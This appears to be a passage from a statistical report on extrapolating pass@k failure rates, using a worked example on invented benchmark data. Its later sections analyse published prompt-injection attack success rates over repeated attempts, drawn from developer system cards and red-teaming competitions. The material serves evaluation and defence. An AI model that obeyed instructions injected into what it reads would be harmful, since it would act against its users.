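| k | pass@k | R(k) | Local exponent since the row above, form (b) | Local exponent since the row above, form (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7% | 73.3% | | |
| 3 | 48.0% | 52.0% | 0.31 | 0.53 |
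| 10 | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 75.4% | 24.6% | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 79.5% | 20.5% | 0.15 | 0.17 |

For example, the last form (b) entry is log(0.246/0.205) / log(100/30) = 0.182/1.204 = 0.15. For form (a), the evaluator replaces each R(k) with −log pass@k, which gives log(0.282/0.229) / 1.204 = 0.17.

The exponent is still changing in both forms. It has more than halved since the stretch from 3 to 10, and nothing suggests it will stay at 0.15.

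| Points in the fit | R(1,000), form (b) | R(1,000), form (a) | R(10,000), form (b) | R(10,000), form (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 9.7% | 7.7% | 5.0% | 3.2% |
| k = 10, 30, 100 | 12.4% | 11.9% | 7.7% | 7.0% |
| k = 30, 100 | 14.5% | 14.3% | 10.2% | 9.8% |

The five-point lines underestimate the failure rate even within the measured range. At k = 100 they give 18.7% and 17.7%, but the evaluator measured 20.5%. The two forms nearly agree when the small values of k are left out of the fit. This agreement shows only that failures have become fairly rare, since both forms still depend on the same uncertain slope.

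For the distribution, a quick substitute for a full likelihood fit is to find the beta distribution that matches pass@1 and R(100). Its parameters are about α = 0.303 and β = 0.833, and it forecasts failure rates of 10.2% and 5.1%. Both numbers fall inside the spread of the lines, which might look like confirmation. But the same distribution gives R(10) = 41%, when the measured value is 33%. It also implies that the ratio of tasks with one success to tasks with none is

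100 × 0.303 / (100 + 0.833 − 1) = 0.30,

or about 12 tasks with a single success. The evaluator saw 5. There are too few nearly solved tasks for a single beta distribution, which suggests a separate group of much harder ones. The five points on the curve would not have shown this so directly.

Sampling error adds further uncertainty. Allowing for the choice of tasks, the measured 20.5% has a standard error of √(0.205 × 0.795 / 200), or 2.9 percentage points. At k = 1,000, the form (b) line through the last two points has a 95% range of roughly 10% to 22%.

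For any distribution of tasks, each further attempt removes no larger a share of the remaining failure than the one before, because easier tasks tend to be solved first. Between k = 30 and k = 100, the failure rate fell to 0.205/0.246 = 0.833 of its earlier value over 70 attempts. Over the next 100 attempts, it can therefore fall to no less than 0.833^(100/70) = 0.77 of its value at k = 100. Ignoring sampling noise, R(200) must lie between 15.8% and 20.5%. The same calculation for k = 1,000 gives a range of 2.0% to 20.5%. The bound R(n)^(k/n) from Singh and Singh uses only the last point and gives a lower limit of 4.2% for R(200).

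A careful reader would therefore not trust the line beyond a few hundred attempts. At k = 200, the measurements alone narrow the answer to a range of about five points. At 1,000, the answer depends mostly on which line the evaluator chooses, and at 10,000, the highest forecast in the table is three times the lowest.

The invented data came from a benchmark in which 80% of tasks follow a Beta(1, 2) distribution and 20% follow a Beta(0.5, 1000), with some rounding. The true failure rates are 19.0% at k = 200, 14.3% at 1,000 and 6.0% at 10,000. No line in the table is close to the true rate at both 1,000 and 10,000. The lines through the last two points are almost exactly right at 1,000 but far too high at 10,000. The five-point form (b) line is much too low at 1,000 but only a percentage point too low at 10,000.

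The evaluator could also measure pass@1,000 directly. A task solved within 100 attempts stays solved, so only the 41 unsolved tasks need more attempts, and the evaluator can stop each one at its first success or its thousandth attempt. This takes at most 41 × 900 = 36,900 attempts, compared with 180,000 for running every task to 1,000. The share of tasks solved within 1,000 attempts is an unbiased estimate of pass@1,000 and requires no fitted curve. On a benchmark with few unsolved tasks, this may well be a better use of effort than improving the fit.

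### When a line is good enough

In the example, the form (b) exponents range from 0.15 to 0.37. If the exponent beyond n is that uncertain, extrapolating tenfold makes the forecast failure rate uncertain by a factor of 10^0.22, or about 1.7.

If the local exponent had instead stayed within 0.03 over a hundredfold range of k, a tenfold extension would be uncertain by a factor of 10^0.03, or 7%. With 200 tasks and 20.5% failure, sampling error alone is 14% of the failure rate, so a better method would gain little. It is reasonable to use the line when the measured range is long, the extension is about tenfold or less, and the exponent is steady enough that the extension's uncertainty is smaller than the sampling error. The exponent should be steady in both forms, because the two biases in form (a) can cancel and make its exponent look steady.

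Making more attempts per request helps the other methods too. When Feng and colleagues went from 50 to 200 attempts per request, the average error of their anchored forecast at k = 1,000 fell from 2.3 percentage points to 1.3.

### Checking a published curve

A reader who has only the published curve can still do some of this. If it gives pass@k for every k up to n, the reader can work out how many tasks had each number of successes. The two most useful numbers are the share of tasks with no success, which is R(n), and the share with exactly one, which is n × (R(n − 1) − R(n)). In the worked example, R(99) is 20.525% and R(100) is 20.5%, so the share with one success is 100 × 0.025% = 2.5%, or 5 tasks. Rounding to a tenth of a percentage point removes the difference between R(99) and R(100), so it is usually easier to ask the author for the counts.

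A reader who has pass@k for only a few values of k can still compute slopes and the limits described above, which hold for independent attempts on the same tasks. If published figures exceed those limits by more than noise could explain, either later attempts used earlier ones or the figures come from different tasks.

Another quick check is to multiply pass@k by the number of tasks. When k equals n, the number of attempts per task, the result must be a whole number. If it isn't, the score came from more than k attempts per task, an average of several runs or an extrapolation.

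Several things should make a reader suspicious:

- The fitted exponent changes with the range of k. An author who reports one fit over one range has not ruled this out.
- The target is far beyond n. At a hundred times n, even an error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the failure rate by a factor of 1.6.
- The author offers a high R² as evidence. The five-point lines in the example have R² values of 0.98 and 0.96.
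- Some forecasts exceed 1, which points to form (c). A forecast of exactly 100% deserves the same suspicion, because Kazdan and colleagues are probably not the only ones to clip such values.
- The author does not state the transformation. On the five points above, the exponent is 0.29 in form (b) and 0.39 in form (a).

Singh and Singh propose a reporting standard that would prevent much of this. Under it, authors would report direct estimates, for k up to n, separately from the range of values that the counts allow at larger k. They would also state that any fitted forecast depends on its model, and report how well that model has predicted held-out attempts.

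### How developers report repeated attacks

The most detailed public figures of 2025 and 2026 concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. A mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat found that reporting varied widely. Anthropic reported success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 on two others. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5. Google had published no injection test for Gemini 3, and Meta showed no results over several attempts.

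Evaluators also often publish a single rate. In a challenge with the UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public attack competitions, ranked models by successful attacks divided by conversations. For one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet this was 1,613 out of 110,089, or 1.47%. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) likewise report a rate per attempt for a later competition. If attempts were independent and the average rate per attempt were 1.47%, the average success rate within 100 attempts could be anywhere from 1.5% to 77%, depending on how much the rate varies between targets.

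A single rate can also rank attacks in the wrong order. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

When developers give several values of k, they are generally reporting measurements. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives coding success rates of 10.0%, 17.5%, 70.0% and 87.5% after 200 attempts, for two models in two settings. These equal 4, 7, 28 and 35 out of 40. The card's computer-use figures, such as 28.6% and 85.7%, correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 14. A later Anthropic card describes tests with 40 coding scenarios and 14 for computer use, so the percentages look like direct counts. VentureBeat's figure of 78.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts at computer use also fits a whole number out of 14. With only 14 scenarios, one more success raises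 the result by about 7 points.

The methods in this report are unsuitable for extrapolating the Opus 4.5 coding and computer-use figures. The attacker refined its attack over the 200 attempts, so the attempts were not independent. The figures also cover only two values of k, which are too few to show whether the curve bends.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's attack success rates from a third test of Opus 4.5 as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The local exponent rises from 0.16 to 0.25 in form (b) and falls from 0.45 to 0.37 in form (a), so neither exponent is constant. If attempts are independent, lines fitted to all three points forecast 76% in form (b) and 84% in form (a) at k = 1,000, while lines through the last two points forecast 79% and 82%. A fair summary is "roughly 75% to 85%, before sampling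 error". At k = 10,000 the forecasts run from 85% to 93%, so the share of attacks still resisted differs by more than a factor of two.

The newer figures give a forecaster much less information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports success rates of 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% after 1, 10 and 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios. It lists 7,124 runs, about 190 per scenario, so k = 15 is well inside the measured range. But only five of those runs succeeded. Given chance variation alone, five successes are compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7.

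Extending this curve to k = 1,000 anyway would give 12% with a form (a) line through the last two points and 4% with a form (b) line. Rounding matters as much as the choice of form. The 0.7% could be anything from 0.65% to 0.75%, and the 1.0% anything from 0.95% to 1.05%, so the form (a) forecast could be anywhere from 6% to 20%. The benchmark also draws on a fixed set of 1,804 attacks, about 49 per scenario, so a thousand attempts would mostly repeat attacks already tried. The forecast would be of little use for predicting how often an attacker who keeps writing new attacks would succeed.

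The card reports a success rate of 0.6% at k = 1 for the older Claude Fable 5. But its per-run rates are 1.13% when a fallback model answered, which happened in 60% of runs, and 1.43% when Fable 5 answered itself. These average about 1.25% across all runs, about twice the rate at k = 1. Unequal numbers of runs per scenario could explain the gap, since pass@1 weights each scenario equally. A reader would need to resolve the gap before fitting a curve.

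The reader can recover every count in another of the card's tests, where an attacker made 200 attempts against Fable 5.1 at each of 14 computer-use scenarios. The attacker succeeded once in each of two scenarios and never in the other 12. If attempts are independent, lines through k = 1 and k = 200 forecast success at k = 2,000 of 20% in form (b) and 33% in form (a). The counts are just as compatible with every scenario having the same success probability of 1 in 1,400 per attempt, which would put success at k = 2,000 at 76%.
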